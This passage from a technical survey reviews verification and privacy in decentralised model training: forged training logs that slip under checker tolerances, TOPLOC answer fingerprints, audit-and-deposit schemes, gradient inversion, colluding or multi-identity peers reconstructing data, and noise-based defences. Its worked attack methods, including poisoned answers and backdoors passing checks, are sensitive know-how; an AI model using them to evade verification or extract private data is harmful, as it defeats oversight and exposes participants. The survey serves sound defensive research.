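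One weakness is that the checker accepts any difference within a fixed tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1, and the log claims that a parameter moved from 1.00 to 1.05. The checker repeats the step with the settings in the log and finds that the parameter stays at 1.00. The difference is 0.05, so the checker accepts the step even though no training produced it. A long series of such steps can lead from random initial parameters to somebody else's finished model. Forging each saved model in the log takes less computing than running the model once. In tests with two image classifiers, these forged logs passed even when the checker repeated every update.

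The check is also weak because the forger knows which updates the checker will repeat. It can train honestly for a few large updates and invent the smaller ones in between. When the checker repeated the five largest updates in each pass, it missed all the invented ones.

Fang and colleagues suggest making the tolerance depend on the size of the update. If u is the update in the log and v is the checker's version, the checker accepts only if

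‖ u − v ‖ < min( ‖u‖, ‖v‖ )

In the example, u is 0.05 and v is 0, so their difference exceeds the limit of 0 and the checker rejects the step. This rule stopped every attack known at the time. Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop future attacks, because nobody has an exact model of how much honest results vary across hardware and software.

The forgeries are less of a problem in shared training than in disputes over who trained a model. The group can set the learning rate and assign the batches itself, so an attacker cannot pick convenient ones. The group can also audit updates at random instead of always choosing the largest. But if the audit tolerates small errors, an attacker can still shift every update in the same direction by slightly less than the limit, as an attacker can under a clipping rule.

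### Fingerprints for generated answers

Checking a generated answer is much cheaper than checking training. A language model writes one token at a time, and for every token the GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory again. A checker who already has the complete answer can process all the tokens in a single pass. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, use this to test whether a peer ran the right model on the right question:

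1. While the peer writes its answer, it looks at the activations of the last layer once every 32 tokens. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, there are 4,096 of them.
2. It keeps the 128 largest values and their positions.
3. It encodes them as a polynomial that has these values at these positions. The result takes up 258 bytes, whereas all the activations for 32 tokens would take up 262 kilobytes.
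4. The checker runs the question and answer through its own copy of the model, finds the 128 largest activations, and compares them with the polynomial's values at the same positions.

The method uses the largest activations because rounding barely affects them. Very small activations often result from two large numbers that almost cancel out, so a tiny rounding error can change them completely.

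The comparison still needs a tolerance. Computers store a number as an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which contains its digits. With the 16-bit number format used in most of the tests, the checker rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas of the others differ too much. When honest peers used other GPUs or other implementations of the same model, at most 28 exponents differed. When a peer secretly added instructions to the question, at least 67 did, and when it used a different model, at least 125 did. Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives. They tested whether the method detects such changes, but did not try to design an attack that stays within the limits.

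The fingerprint added 0.26 milliseconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes reinforcement learning with answers from untrusted machines, reports that checking is up to 100 times faster than generating. At that speed, a group could check every answer in about 1% of the time it took to generate them.

#### Running the model on text it did not write

TOPLOC shows that the model processed a piece of text, but not that the model wrote it. A peer could generate the answer with a small model, run the large model over it once, and submit a valid fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot detect this. The poisoned answers from the previous section should also pass the check, since an attacker could insert a phrase by hand and then run the correct model over the result.

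*INTELLECT-2* also checks how a peer chose its tokens and whether its data are plausible. Blagoev and colleagues use a simple check of token choice, testing whether each token was among the likely ones. A stricter check would prescribe the random numbers a peer uses to pick its tokens and confirm that they lead to the submitted answer. Rounding differences would still cause occasional disagreements when two tokens are almost equally likely.

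Ong and colleagues list further limits. A model that has been slightly fine-tuned, or that runs with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, is hard to distinguish from the original. Somebody might also search for questions that cause unusually large rounding errors, so that honest peers fail the check. The fingerprint only covers how answers are generated, so it cannot show that a peer computed a gradient correctly.

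### Proofs that need no repetition

Cryptographic proofs let a peer show that it ran a program correctly without anyone repeating the work. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing anything about the peer's private data. The peer commits to its inputs, then expresses the program as a list of equations and produces a proof that it knows numbers satisfying all of them. The checker can test this proof without solving the equations, and an incorrect result has practically no chance of passing.

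Arun and colleagues say that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the task itself. They cite work from 2024 on a model with 125 million parameters, in which the proof took more than a minute for one pass through the model and about 15 minutes for one training step. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take more than three months, and this model is far smaller than those in most of the previous section's experiments.

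Ong and colleagues estimate that one proof for a model with 13 billion parameters takes roughly 15 minutes. They conclude that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about three weeks, but this assumes a separate proof for each token. Proving a single pass over the finished answer, the shortcut TOPLOC uses, should be much faster. Ong and colleagues also point out that rewriting a model as equations restricts the functions it can use and makes it less accurate.

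Trusted hardware avoids this overhead by relying on the processor's manufacturer instead of mathematics. The processor runs the program in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner cannot read or change. It then uses a secret key that the manufacturer built in to sign a statement of which program it ran. The checker only has to verify the signature, and the calculation runs at close to normal speed if the processor supports this mode.

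This arrangement is weakest when strangers supply the machines, because a potential attacker owns the processor and has unlimited time to tamper with it. Anyone who extracts a key can sign false statements from an ordinary computer. Home graphics cards also generally lack the feature, so requiring it would exclude many volunteers. A valid signature, like a valid cryptographic proof, shows only that the peer ran the program on certain inputs. It does not show that those inputs were safe, so a peer that correctly processes a poisoned web page would still pass the check.

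### When random audits deter cheating

Auditing only a few tasks can still work if peers lose enough when caught cheating. *INTELLECT-2* describes rewarding peers for valid batches and penalising them for invalid ones. Since peers don't know which batches the checker will examine, it is in their interest to do all the work honestly.

Suppose an auditor repeats a randomly chosen 2% of all batches, and a peer fakes 50. The probability that the auditor catches at least one fake is

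1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64

Now suppose a faked batch earns the peer an amount g if nobody audits it. If the auditor does pick it, the peer earns nothing for that batch and loses a deposit D. Faking is unprofitable on average if

0.02 · D > 0.98 · g, which means D > 49 · g

The peer faces the same choice before every batch, so having escaped several times does not make the next fake any safer. The necessary deposit falls quickly as the auditor checks more:

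| Share of batches audited | Chance of catching a peer that fakes 50 | Deposit needed, in multiples of g |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 99 |
| 2% | 64% | 49 |
| 5% | 92% | 19 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 9 |

The calculation assumes that audits are perfect. If an audit catches only half of the fakes it examines, auditing 2% of the batches is equivalent to auditing 1% perfectly, and the deposit has to be 99 times the gain. Audits can also wrongly fail honest work. If rounding differences cause one honest batch in 1,000 to fail its audit, a peer that submits 10,000 batches goes through about 200 audits and has an 18% chance of losing its deposit. A wider tolerance reduces this risk but lets more fakes through.

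A peer must also have one lasting identity, or at least be unable to withdraw its deposit before the audits finish. If the only penalty is a ban and new names are free, D is practically zero.

Finally, the calculation assumes that peers cheat to save computing costs, but a saboteur weighs the deposit against the damage to the model. A 2% audit misses a single false result 98% of the time. With a deposit of 49g, a saboteur loses an average of 0.02 · 49g, or slightly less than g, by sending one false result. A deposit just large enough to deter lazy peers therefore lets a saboteur attack for about the price of one batch, and an attacker with a strong enough motive may accept losing the whole deposit.

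#### Damage before the audit

Dolatabadi and colleagues object that random sampling fails against attacks that ruin training within a few steps. If five false messages are enough, there is a 90% chance that a 2% audit examines none of them. Even if the audit picks one, the other peers may have used the message before the auditor finishes. SENTINEL therefore monitors every message as it passes between pipeline stages, but it can only check whether a message looks normal.

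The group could instead wait for the audit before using a result. This is practical for generated answers, which are quick to check. Waiting is harder with gradients and activations, because the next step needs the result and repeating the calculation takes about as long as doing it the first time. To catch every false result in time, the auditor would also have to check every result, which means doing all the work twice.

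If a late audit exposes an attacker, the group can return to an earlier copy of the model and repeat the training without that peer. This discards the honest work everyone else has done since that copy was saved. The group also has to decide how far back to go, because the audit shows that one batch was false but not when the peer started cheating.

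## What peers can learn about each other's data

Groups that train on public text have little to hide from each other, but other groups train together because they can't share their data. Hospitals, for example, may want a common diagnostic model without showing each other patient records. Supporters of gossip training often say it protects privacy better than federated training because no server collects everyone's updates, each peer communicates with only a few neighbours, and a distant peer's contribution arrives only after repeated averaging. Pasquini and colleagues found no evidence for this claim in the papers that made it, so they tested it.

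### How updates reveal training data

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular example was in someone's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, learning that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on. Pasquini and colleagues compute a score from the model's prediction and the correct label, and guess that an example was in the training data if the score is below a threshold. They test equal numbers of members and non-members, so blind guessing is right half the time, and an attack that is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.1 over guessing.

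Gradient inversion reconstructs training examples from a gradient. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by one parameter each and adds a third parameter. If the inputs are 3 and 5 and the prediction is 0.2 too high, the gradient of half the squared error is 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives back 3 and 5. This shortcut rarely works on larger networks, so the attacker instead makes up an example, calculates its gradient, and adjusts the example until its gradient resembles the real one. Reconstruction is harder when the real gradient is an average over a large batch.

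### Models that mostly reflect nearby data

A peer's model reflects its own and its neighbours' data more than anybody else's, which Pasquini and colleagues call local generalisation. In their chain of five peers, every peer gives equal weight to its own model and each neighbour's. An update from the fifth peer passes through the fourth, third and second, which each average three models, and then reaches the first, which averages two:

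1/3 · 1/3 · 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/54

The second peer's update reaches the first with a weight of 1/2, which is 27 times as much. When Pasquini and colleagues tested the first peer's model on everyone's training data, its error was higher on data from peers farther along the chain. Anyone who receives this model can therefore look for traces of just a few peers' data. In federated learning, by contrast, a client sees only a global model to which all clients have contributed equally.

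To measure the difference, they trained image classifiers on three standard sets of photographs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10. The graphs included the torus of 36 peers, random graphs in which every peer has the same number of links, and a real social network of 32 people with an average of 5.7 links each. In each of 16 runs, a randomly chosen peer attacked the models its neighbours sent. For comparison, a federated client attacked the global model.

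Models learn at different speeds under gossip and federated training, and a model leaks more about its training data when it overfits. Pasquini and colleagues therefore compared the two methods at equal generalisation error. For gossip, they measured this error on the average of all the peers' models.

Gossip leaked more than federated training until the peers' models converged, after which the two methods leaked about equally. Even when the generalisation error was close to zero and the federated model revealed almost nothing, the gossiping peers' models revealed some of their training data. Although the average model did not overfit, the individual models still carried traces of their owners' examples. Larger networks of 64 and 128 peers leaked more. Every peer in these tests had a random share of the same dataset, and data split unevenly between peers would probably make the individual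 models leak more.

Adding links between peers reduces this kind of leakage. In random graphs of 36 peers, membership inference became less accurate as the researchers raised the number of links per peer from 3 to 24. Robust averaging can increase the leakage. ClippedGossip, for example, limits how far neighbours can pull a peer's model, which ties the model more closely to the peer's own data. ClippedGossip tended to increase leakage in a test of the echo attack, which makes a victim memorise its own examples.

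### Subtracting what the neighbours contributed

More links also give an attacker more messages to compare. Pasquini and colleagues call this advantage system knowledge. A peer that receives several models can estimate what one neighbour's data contributed:

isolated contribution ≈ m · (victim's model) − (sum of the other models)

Here m is the number of models the attacker has, including its own. If the victim's parameter is 1.2 and the other three models have 1.0, the result is 4 · 1.2 − 3 = 1.8. This multiplies the victim's difference from the others by four, which makes the influence of its data easier to detect. The method works best when the models are fairly similar, because the other models give a good estimate of what all the models have in common. When the models are far apart, the attacker does better by examining the victim's model directly. The attacker can judge which method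 to use from the models it receives.

With enough links, the attacker can recover a neighbour's exact gradient. The victim sends

message = starting model − η · gradient

where η is the learning rate. The starting model is the average of the messages that the victim and its neighbours sent in the previous round. Suppose these messages were 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6, so the victim started at 1.3, and it now sends 1.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, its gradient must be (1.3 − 1.25) / 0.1 = 0.5.

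As in the state-override attack, the attacker therefore must be linked to the victim and all its neighbours. In the torus of 36 peers, no single peer meets this condition, because two linked peers have no other neighbour in common. But the attacker also knows the starting model in the first round, when everyone has the same parameters, and again if all the models converge. Peers could start from different parameters, but this can impair learning. Networks that change their links every round are also vulnerable, because the attacker needs the right links for only two consecutive rounds.

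Pasquini and colleagues used recovered gradients to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images from a batch of 16. A federated server would get equally good reconstructions with the same batch size. They also reconstructed STL10 photographs from a batch of 64 after using the state-override attack to choose the victim's parameters.

Adding links thus reduces local generalisation but increases system knowledge. In a fully connected network, local generalisation disappears, but every peer receives every other peer's individual updates. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that, on any graph, a curious peer learns more than a curious federated client. In ordinary federated training, however, the server sees every client's update, so gossip could still benefit people who trust their neighbours but not the server, provided more distant peers cannot reconstruct their data.

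### Reconstructing data from several links away

El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024) showed in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* that peers can sometimes reconstruct the private data of others they are not directly connected to. The attackers follow the protocol and only analyse the messages they receive, but they know the communication graph and all the mixing weights.

The attack is easiest to follow when peers only average fixed numbers. Take a chain of three peers with the attacker at one end, holding 2. The middle peer first sends the attacker its own number, 5. It then averages all three numbers with equal weights and sends the result, 6. The three numbers must add up to 18, so the attacker subtracts 2 and 5 and learns that the far peer holds 11, although that peer never sent it anything. In a longer chain, each further exchange adds one unknown number and one equation, so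 the attacker can eventually work out every number.

Dilution alone therefore does not protect data. If a message contains 1/54 of someone's value and the attacker knows the rest of the message, the attacker can recover the value by subtracting the rest and multiplying by 54. This also multiplies any error in the message by 54, so adding noise can be an effective defence.

On other graphs, some values may remain hidden. If two peers always have the same weight in the messages that reach the attacker, the attacker can learn only the sum of their values. Which values are exposed depends on the graph and the mixing weights, not the data, so an organiser can check in advance which peers are at risk. In tests on random graphs, a single attacker typically recovered the values of many peers outside its neighbourhood. The share it recovered tended to rise with its number of links (rank correlation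 0.94).

Real training is harder to attack because each peer computes a new gradient in every round, so the attacker gains unknowns as fast as equations. El Mrini and colleagues assume that each peer's gradient consists of a fixed part and random fluctuations. They estimate the fixed parts that best fit all the messages, then apply gradient inversion to those estimates. They acknowledge that real gradients typically violate this assumption, but the attack tolerates small violations.

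In one test, 31 peers formed a chain with the attacker at one end. When the peers trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10, the attacker obtained informative reconstructions of images from up to 28 links away. When they trained a small neural network on handwritten digits, the reconstructions were accurate up to 26 links away.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. Each peer held a single example, and the researchers started the attack on the simple classifier when it was close to convergence. The digit test used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so low that the gradients stayed nearly constant. On another graph, they counted an image as recovered even if the typical error per pixel was almost a third of the full brightness range. The tests show that distance alone does not protect data, but an ordinary training run with larger datasets and a higher learning rate would probably reveal less.

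Some measures that help training also help this attack. Running several exchanges per gradient step keeps the peers' models close together, which Kong and colleagues recommended for accuracy, but it also gives the attacker several equations for the same set of gradients.

### When a limited view protects privacy

Differential privacy replaces exact messages with noisy ones. It requires that, for any set S of possible observations,

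P(observations in S, given a peer's data) ≤ e^ε · P(observations in S, given other data in their place) + δ

A small ε means that whatever an observer sees would have been almost as likely if the peer had held different data. With ε = 1, the probability of an observation can change by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from the tiny allowance δ. With ε = 10, the factor can be as high as about 22,000, which is a weak guarantee.

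The amount of noise needed depends on what an attacker might see. If everyone trusts a server, it can sum the true values and add noise once. Under local differential privacy, peers assume that an attacker reads every message, so each has to add the full amount of noise to its own value. With 100 peers, the error in the sum is typically ten times as large as with a trusted server.

*Privacy Amplification by Decentralization* (Cyffers and Bellet, 2020) argues that this is needlessly pessimistic, because a peer sees only the messages it sends and receives. Its definition, network differential privacy, applies the inequality above to what each peer sees. In one example, peers pass a running total around a ring, and each adds its own value. They need to add noise only about once per lap, because each peer sees the total only on its turn. The error is as small as with a trusted server.

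Two colluding peers can defeat this scheme if they are on either side of the victim. If the total is 40 before it reaches the victim and 47 afterwards, they know that the victim added 7. Cyffers and Bellet therefore also study a method in which each peer trains the model on its own data, adds noise and passes it to a randomly chosen peer. With c colluders among n peers, the privacy guarantee is as strong as it would be with n/c peers and no collusion.

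In a test with 2,000 peers that each held eight housing records, this method was nearly as accurate as training with a trusted server. With ε = 1, training under local differential privacy failed altogether. But the proof assumes that peers do not know who sent them the model or who receives it next. Without this secrecy, the full theoretical benefit requires the number of training steps to be proportional to the square of the number of peers, and training rarely runs that long in practice. *From Noisy Fixed-Point Iterations to Private ADMM for Centralized and Federated Learning* (2023) proved a gain of the same order for a different training algorithm, also on a fully connected network.

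#### Noise that spreads by gossip

In ordinary gossip, all the peers exchange messages at once. Cyffers, Even and colleagues (2022), in *Muffliato*, analyse this case. Every peer adds noise to its value once, and the peers then average repeatedly with their neighbours. The most that one message can leak about peer u is

L · (weight of u)² / (sum of all the squared weights)

where L is the leakage if the observer saw u's noisy value directly. The weights are those with which the peers' values enter the message. The leakage from separate messages adds up.

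In a ring with mixing weights of one third, a neighbour's third message combines five peers' values with weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. It leaks 9/19 of L about the neighbour itself but only 1/19 of L about a peer two links beyond the neighbour. A message's leakage across all peers always adds up to L, so a message that combines more values leaks less about each peer on average. An observer that receives 80 messages in a network of 2,000 peers learns 80/2,000 of L about each peer on average, or 4% of the leakage under local differential privacy.

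The average hides large differences. Immediate neighbours gain nothing, because their first messages contain their noisy values before any averaging. The benefit also depends heavily on the graph. The table shows how the squared error grows with the number of peers, n, when every graph must meet the same limit on average leakage, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Communication graph | Squared error relative to a trusted server |
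|---|---|
| Ring | n times as large |
| Torus | √n times as large |
| Exponential graph | About the same |
| Fully connected, all peers sending at once | n times as large |

The ring and the fully connected network do no better than local differential privacy. Information spreads so slowly in a ring that peers need many exchanges, while in a fully connected network every peer receives every other peer's noisy value directly. The exponential graph avoids both problems because each peer has few links but information still spreads quickly.

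Every gradient step leaks a little more information. In one experiment, Cyffers and colleagues therefore drew a new random graph after each step so that no peer always had the same neighbours. With 2,000 and 4,000 peers, leakage between every pair of peers was clearly lower than under local differential privacy. Accuracy was similar to that with a trusted server. The experiment used a simple classifier, and their proof of accuracy covers only problems with a single best solution, which excludes neural networks. *Privacy Preserving Gossip Learning* (2026) proposes a different noisy training method and reports regaining the accuracy lost to noise, but its experiments also use small benchmarks, such as handwritten digits.

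### Where the attacks and the guarantees conflict

Cyffers and Bellet helped develop both the attack on distant peers and the guarantees. The results are compatible because they depend on different assumptions.

| Result | Noise | Communication graph | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient recovery (Pasquini and colleagues) | None | Attacker has links to the victim and all its neighbours | Not needed |
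| Reconstruction across several links (El Mrini and colleagues) | None | Attacker knows the graph and the weights | Not needed, but helps |
| Guarantee for a running total (Cyffers and Bellet) | About once per lap | Ring | Two colluders can break it |
| Guarantee for random passing (Cyffers and Bellet) | At every step | Fully connected, with a hidden path | Weakens it gradually |
| Guarantee for gossip (Cyffers and colleagues) | From every peer | Any, but the benefit varies | Colluders combine what they see |

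All of them agree that peers who send exact messages have no guarantee of privacy, and that nearby peers can learn more than distant ones. On Facebook friendship networks, El Mrini and colleagues found that reconstruction was much more likely within a circle of friends than between circles, and Cyffers and colleagues found that noisy messages leaked little outside a person's own circle.

Researchers disagree on whether gossip offers any advantage over federated training. Pasquini and colleagues argue that federated clients can add noise too, and that a server makes the most efficient methods easier to use. Cyffers and colleagues show that gossip can match the accuracy of training with a trusted server, without needing one. The better arrangement for privacy therefore depends partly on whether participants would rather trust a server or rely on the communication graph and on limited collusion.

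The second option is a poor fit for open networks. A stranger who can choose its neighbours can connect directly to the victim, so distance no longer protects the victim. An attacker with many fake identities can also pool what they all see. If the victim adds noise to every update, as in the gossip method, it still has local differential privacy, but this protection may be weak if the noise level was chosen for distant observers. The guarantees also assume that everyone follows the protocol.

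### Sending models in pieces

Peers can also limit what each neighbour sees without adding noise. *Shatter*, the system in *Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (2024), divides a model into chunks and sends them through several virtual nodes, which are separate network identities run by the same peer. A recipient gets a chunk without knowing which other chunks belong with it. If all the chunks came from one recognisable sender, an attacker could put them back together.

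Sending only one of eight chunks per round made membership inference harder, but accuracy was 16.9 percentage points lower than with an ordinary gossip method. Much of the privacy gain came from the low learning rate this version needed, which made the updates smaller. Sending all eight chunks through separate virtual nodes raised accuracy by 19.8 points, making it slightly higher than with the ordinary method.

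The protection depends on the attacker being unable to tell which chunks belong together. An attacker with many identities could collect more chunks and so have more chances to match them. *FedBGS* (2026) also sends models in segments, but still clips gradients and adds noise, on the grounds that gossip alone does not give enough privacy.

### Colluding peers that see only sums

Secure aggregation uses cryptography so that each peer sees only the weighted sum of its neighbours' models (see "Why hiding updates and inspecting them conflict"). But in a sparse graph, different peers receive different sums, and *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows how colluding peers can combine these sums.

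Suppose three colluders learn that x₁ + x₂ = 3, x₂ + x₃ = 5 and x₁ + x₃ = 4. Adding the first and last sums and subtracting the middle one gives 2x₁ = 2, so x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and x₃ = 3. In a real network, the colluders may not know which peers or weights went into each sum. But the weights are simple fractions and the same for every parameter, so a model with thousands of parameters gives the colluders thousands of sums with the same unknown weights. Yu and colleagues recover the weights with lattice reduction, a codebreaking technique that searches for combinations of small whole numbers.

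The attack has a unique solution only if the part of the graph under attack contains at least as many colluders as honest peers and the colluders see sufficiently different sums. In a fully connected network with equal weights, all the colluders see the same sum, so the attack fails. The researchers tested parts of simulated networks that looked vulnerable and checked whether the correct weights were among the candidates the method found.

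| Network | Share of peers colluding | Trials in which the correct weights were among the candidates | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 peers, 20 links | 60% | 98% | 1,497 |
| 10 peers, 20 links | 80% | 100% | 18 |
| 20 peers, 40 links | 70% | 72% | 4,053 |
| 20 peers, 40 links | 80% | 97% | 328 |

When there are many candidate solutions, the colluders can't be sure which one is right, though knowing who their neighbours are helps them narrow the list. Even some wrong solutions produced recognisable images. The correct solution reproduced one short text message word for word.

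The colluders can recover exact updates only in the first round, when everyone knows the starting model. In later rounds they can recover the honest peers' current models but cannot separate the latest update from the rest of the model. They may also be unable to tell which model belongs to which peer. Hospitals that know each other would be unlikely to form a coalition of 60%, but on an open network a single attacker could create one by registering enough identities.

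## Why hiding updates and inspecting them conflict

A neighbour can extract information about a peer's training data from its updates, so peers who want to keep their data private have good reason to hide their updates. But the robust rules that limit poisoning work by comparing updates. A group that wants both protections has to detect harmful updates without learning their contents.

### Sums that hide attackers

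Secure aggregation lets a group add up its members' updates without revealing any individual update. Suppose peer A's update is 4, B's is 7 and C's is 1. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number: 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 30 for B and C. In each pair, one peer adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it. A sends 4 + 50 + 20 = 74, B sends 7 − 50 + 30 = −13, and C sends 1 − 20 − 30 = −49. The messages add up to 12, the correct sum, because the random numbers cancel. In practice, peers draw these numbers from such a wide range that a single message reveals nothing about the sender's update.

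If C is malicious and uses 100 instead of 1, the total becomes 111. The receiver may notice that the total is large, but without the individual values it cannot tell who caused this, and it has nothing to trim or clip.

Hiding updates prevents some sabotage. Pasquini and colleagues point out that secure aggregation blocks the state-override attack, because the attacker must know the other neighbours' models to cancel them out. But an attacker who only wants to ruin the victim's model can still send a huge value without knowing those models.

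### Checking an update without reading it

One remedy is a range proof, a zero-knowledge proof that a hidden update lies within agreed limits. This would rule out the 100. But as with clipping, an attacker can keep pushing the model in small steps within those limits, and a subtle backdoor also passes.

Such checks can require a lot of communication. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) reviews several systems that combine secure aggregation with tests of the hidden inputs. In one of them, DP-BREM+, each participant's traffic grows with the size of the model, the number of participants and the number of attackers the system must tolerate. The paper describes the tests in an earlier system, EIFFeL, as heuristic because they are not based on a formally robust rule.

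Peers can also compute the distances between hidden updates and reveal only the distances. BREA does this for a server, which then picks the updates closest to the others. But a full table of distances shows how the updates lie relative to each other, and so which participants have similar data. It would reveal, for example, that one hospital's patients are unlike the other hospitals'.

A system called SHARE reveals the average update of each random group and applies a robust rule to these averages. As with bucketing, one attacker corrupts its whole group's average, so larger groups give more privacy but less robustness.

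### Two identities that subtract

Even a perfectly secure sum can expose an individual update if an attacker obtains two sums that differ in one participant. Suppose the attacker runs two identities and the victim's update is 3. The first identity is linked to the victim and to two other peers, whose updates are 4 and 5. The second is linked only to those two peers. After removing its own contributions, the attacker has a sum of 12 from the first identity and 9 from the second, and subtracting them gives the victim's update, 3.

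Pasquini and colleagues note that this attack works with any secure aggregation protocol, including those running on trusted hardware, because both sums are legitimate results. Requiring a minimum group size doesn't prevent it if both groups meet the minimum. In a fully connected network, where everyone has the same neighbours, the second identity can pretend that the victim has dropped out. Practical protocols have to tolerate dropouts, so they would compute the sum without the victim.

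A federated client cannot do this, because the server decides whose updates go into the sum and sends everyone the same result. On a fixed communication graph, the attacker needs two positions with suitable neighbours, and an organiser could avoid creating such pairs. If peers choose their own neighbours, the attacker can request the links it needs. The coalitions that Yu and colleagues studied had to be at least as large as the group of honest peers they attacked, but an attacker that chooses its own connections needs only two identities.

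Noise in the sum may not protect the victim either. Twenty peers can each add a twentieth of the noise variance they want in their total. But if the other peers send the same noisy updates to both identities, their noise cancels in the subtraction along with their updates. The victim then has only its own noise to protect it, with a twentieth of the intended variance.

### Noise that hides outliers

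Peers can avoid relying on secure aggregation by adding enough noise to their own updates for differential privacy. The noise makes honest updates harder to tell from false ones, especially in large models. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and each peer clips its update to a length of 1 and then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every parameter. The length of the noise is about

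0.01 · √1,000,000 = 10

An honest update is then about ten times as long as before, and two honest updates are about 14 apart. A malicious peer can send a noiseless vector of length 10, which is about as long as an honest update and also about 14 away from each of them. If ten of 100 peers send the same vector, they shift the average by 10 · 10 / 100 = 1. The 90 honest peers can contribute at most 0.9, even if their updates all point the same way. Without the noise, a length limit of 1 would have limited the attackers' shift to 0.1.

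Measuring lengths and distances therefore fails here, but ten identical vectors can still be detected because the updates vary most along the direction those vectors share. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) bases a rule called SMEA on this idea. For every way of leaving out as many updates as there may be attackers, SMEA measures how much the remaining updates vary in their most variable direction. It then averages the group for which this variation is smallest.

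#### The price of privacy and robustness together

They also proved how much accuracy any method must give up. Suppose n participants hold m examples each, f of them are malicious, the model has d parameters, and G² limits the variance between honest gradients. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the error is at least

d / (ε² · n · m²) + (f / n) · 1 / (ε² · m²) + (f / n) · G²

The term with d is the error that privacy adds when everyone is honest. The term with G² is the error that robustness adds when data are uneven, and it remains even without privacy. The middle term is the further error from requiring both privacy and robustness. It is f/d times the term with d, so with ten attackers and a million parameters it is 100,000 times smaller.

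In theory, then, noise need not add much to the error that comes with robustness. But SMEA, the rule that achieves this, is practical only with a small number of participants. With 100 participants and ten attackers, it would have to compare about 17 trillion groups. For simpler rules, such as the median of each parameter, the middle term of the guarantee has an extra factor of d, which would make it ten times the error due to privacy alone in this example.

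The proof of the privacy term covers only very strong privacy, with ε below about 0.007 for 100 participants who each have 1,000 examples. The proof of the middle term covers any ε below 1.

Allouah and colleagues assume a server that follows the protocol but may try to infer private data from what it receives, and participants who don't communicate with one another. The lower bound should also hold for gossip training if every peer adds enough independent noise to protect its data from someone who reads all its messages. A server could run the gossip method by relaying those messages, so gossip cannot do better than the best method with a server. This argument fails if peers share secrets, or if the privacy guarantee assumes that each observer sees only some of the messages.

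The favourable result for the middle term does not easily carry over to decentralised training, because SMEA needs all the updates in one place and a sparse graph adds the connectivity requirements described in "Averaging rules that tolerate malicious neighbours".

The conflict comes from adding noise before applying the robust rule. According to work cited by Allouah and colleagues, the two protections can support each other if a trusted server applies the rule first and then adds noise to the result. Both protections then require that no single participant can change the result much. Unvetted participants without a trusted server need another way to get this effect.

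### Noise that cancels between neighbours

*The Privacy Power of Correlated Noise in Decentralized Learning* (Allouah, Koloskova and colleagues, 2024) introduces DECOR, which applies the idea behind secure aggregation to noise. Each pair of neighbours agrees on a random seed once before training. In every round, both generate the same noise from the seed, and one adds it to its gradient while the other subtracts it. Each peer also adds a small amount of independent noise. Averaging gradually cancels the paired noise, leaving the independent noise to protect the average.

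Against an eavesdropper who reads every message but knows none of the seeds, the leakage per round is at most proportional to

1 / (n · s²) + (1 − 1/n) / (s² + μ · c²)

where s² is the variance of the independent noise, c² is that of the paired noise, and μ is the algebraic connectivity of the communication graph. In a fully connected network of 100 peers, μ is 100. If both variances are 1, the expression equals 0.02, compared with 1 if there is no paired noise. In a ring of 100, μ is only 0.004, so the paired noise would need a variance of about 25,000 to achieve the same protection. Because neighbours average it away, even this much noise slows training without setting a permanent limit on accuracy.

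Curious neighbours are harder to defend against because they know some of the seeds. If a peer has only one neighbour, that neighbour can subtract all of the peer's paired noise. The main guarantee for this case therefore requires the graph to stay connected when any one peer is removed, and peers not to pool their seeds. An extension covers some collusion, but if all the other peers collude, only the independent noise still protects the remaining peer.

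In tests with 16 peers, a small digit-recognition network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy compared with using a trusted server, even when the peers were connected in a ring. With ordinary local noise, accuracy was almost ten points lower at the strictest privacy setting. The tests considered only an outside eavesdropper, and all the peers were honest.

Two later papers improve the privacy side. *Optimizing Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning with Generalized Correlated Noise* (Rodio, Chen and Larsson, 2025) fits the noise to the whole graph and its mixing weights, and in its experiments more of the noise cancels than with pairwise noise. *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning* (Koskela and Kulkarni, 2025) returns to independent noise and proves that gossip can match the privacy of a trusted server if the mixing weights meet a condition that an organiser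 can check by computer.

#### When a robust rule breaks the cancellation

Paired noise cancels only if both peers' updates are averaged, but a robust rule may discard one of them. Suppose two honest peers both have a gradient of 1 and share noise of 5. One adds the noise and sends 6, the other subtracts it and sends −4, and their average is 1. If a robust rule discards the 6 as an outlier, the −4 remains with nothing to cancel its noise. A malicious peer can also leave noise in the average by not subtracting the noise it agreed on.

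*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) addresses this with a method called CafCor. Every pair of participants shares a seed, and a server filters the noisy updates. The filter finds the direction in which the updates vary most and reduces the weight of those farthest out along it. It repeats this several times and returns the average from the step where the variation along that step's direction was smallest. The filter follows the same idea as SMEA but avoids trying every possible group.

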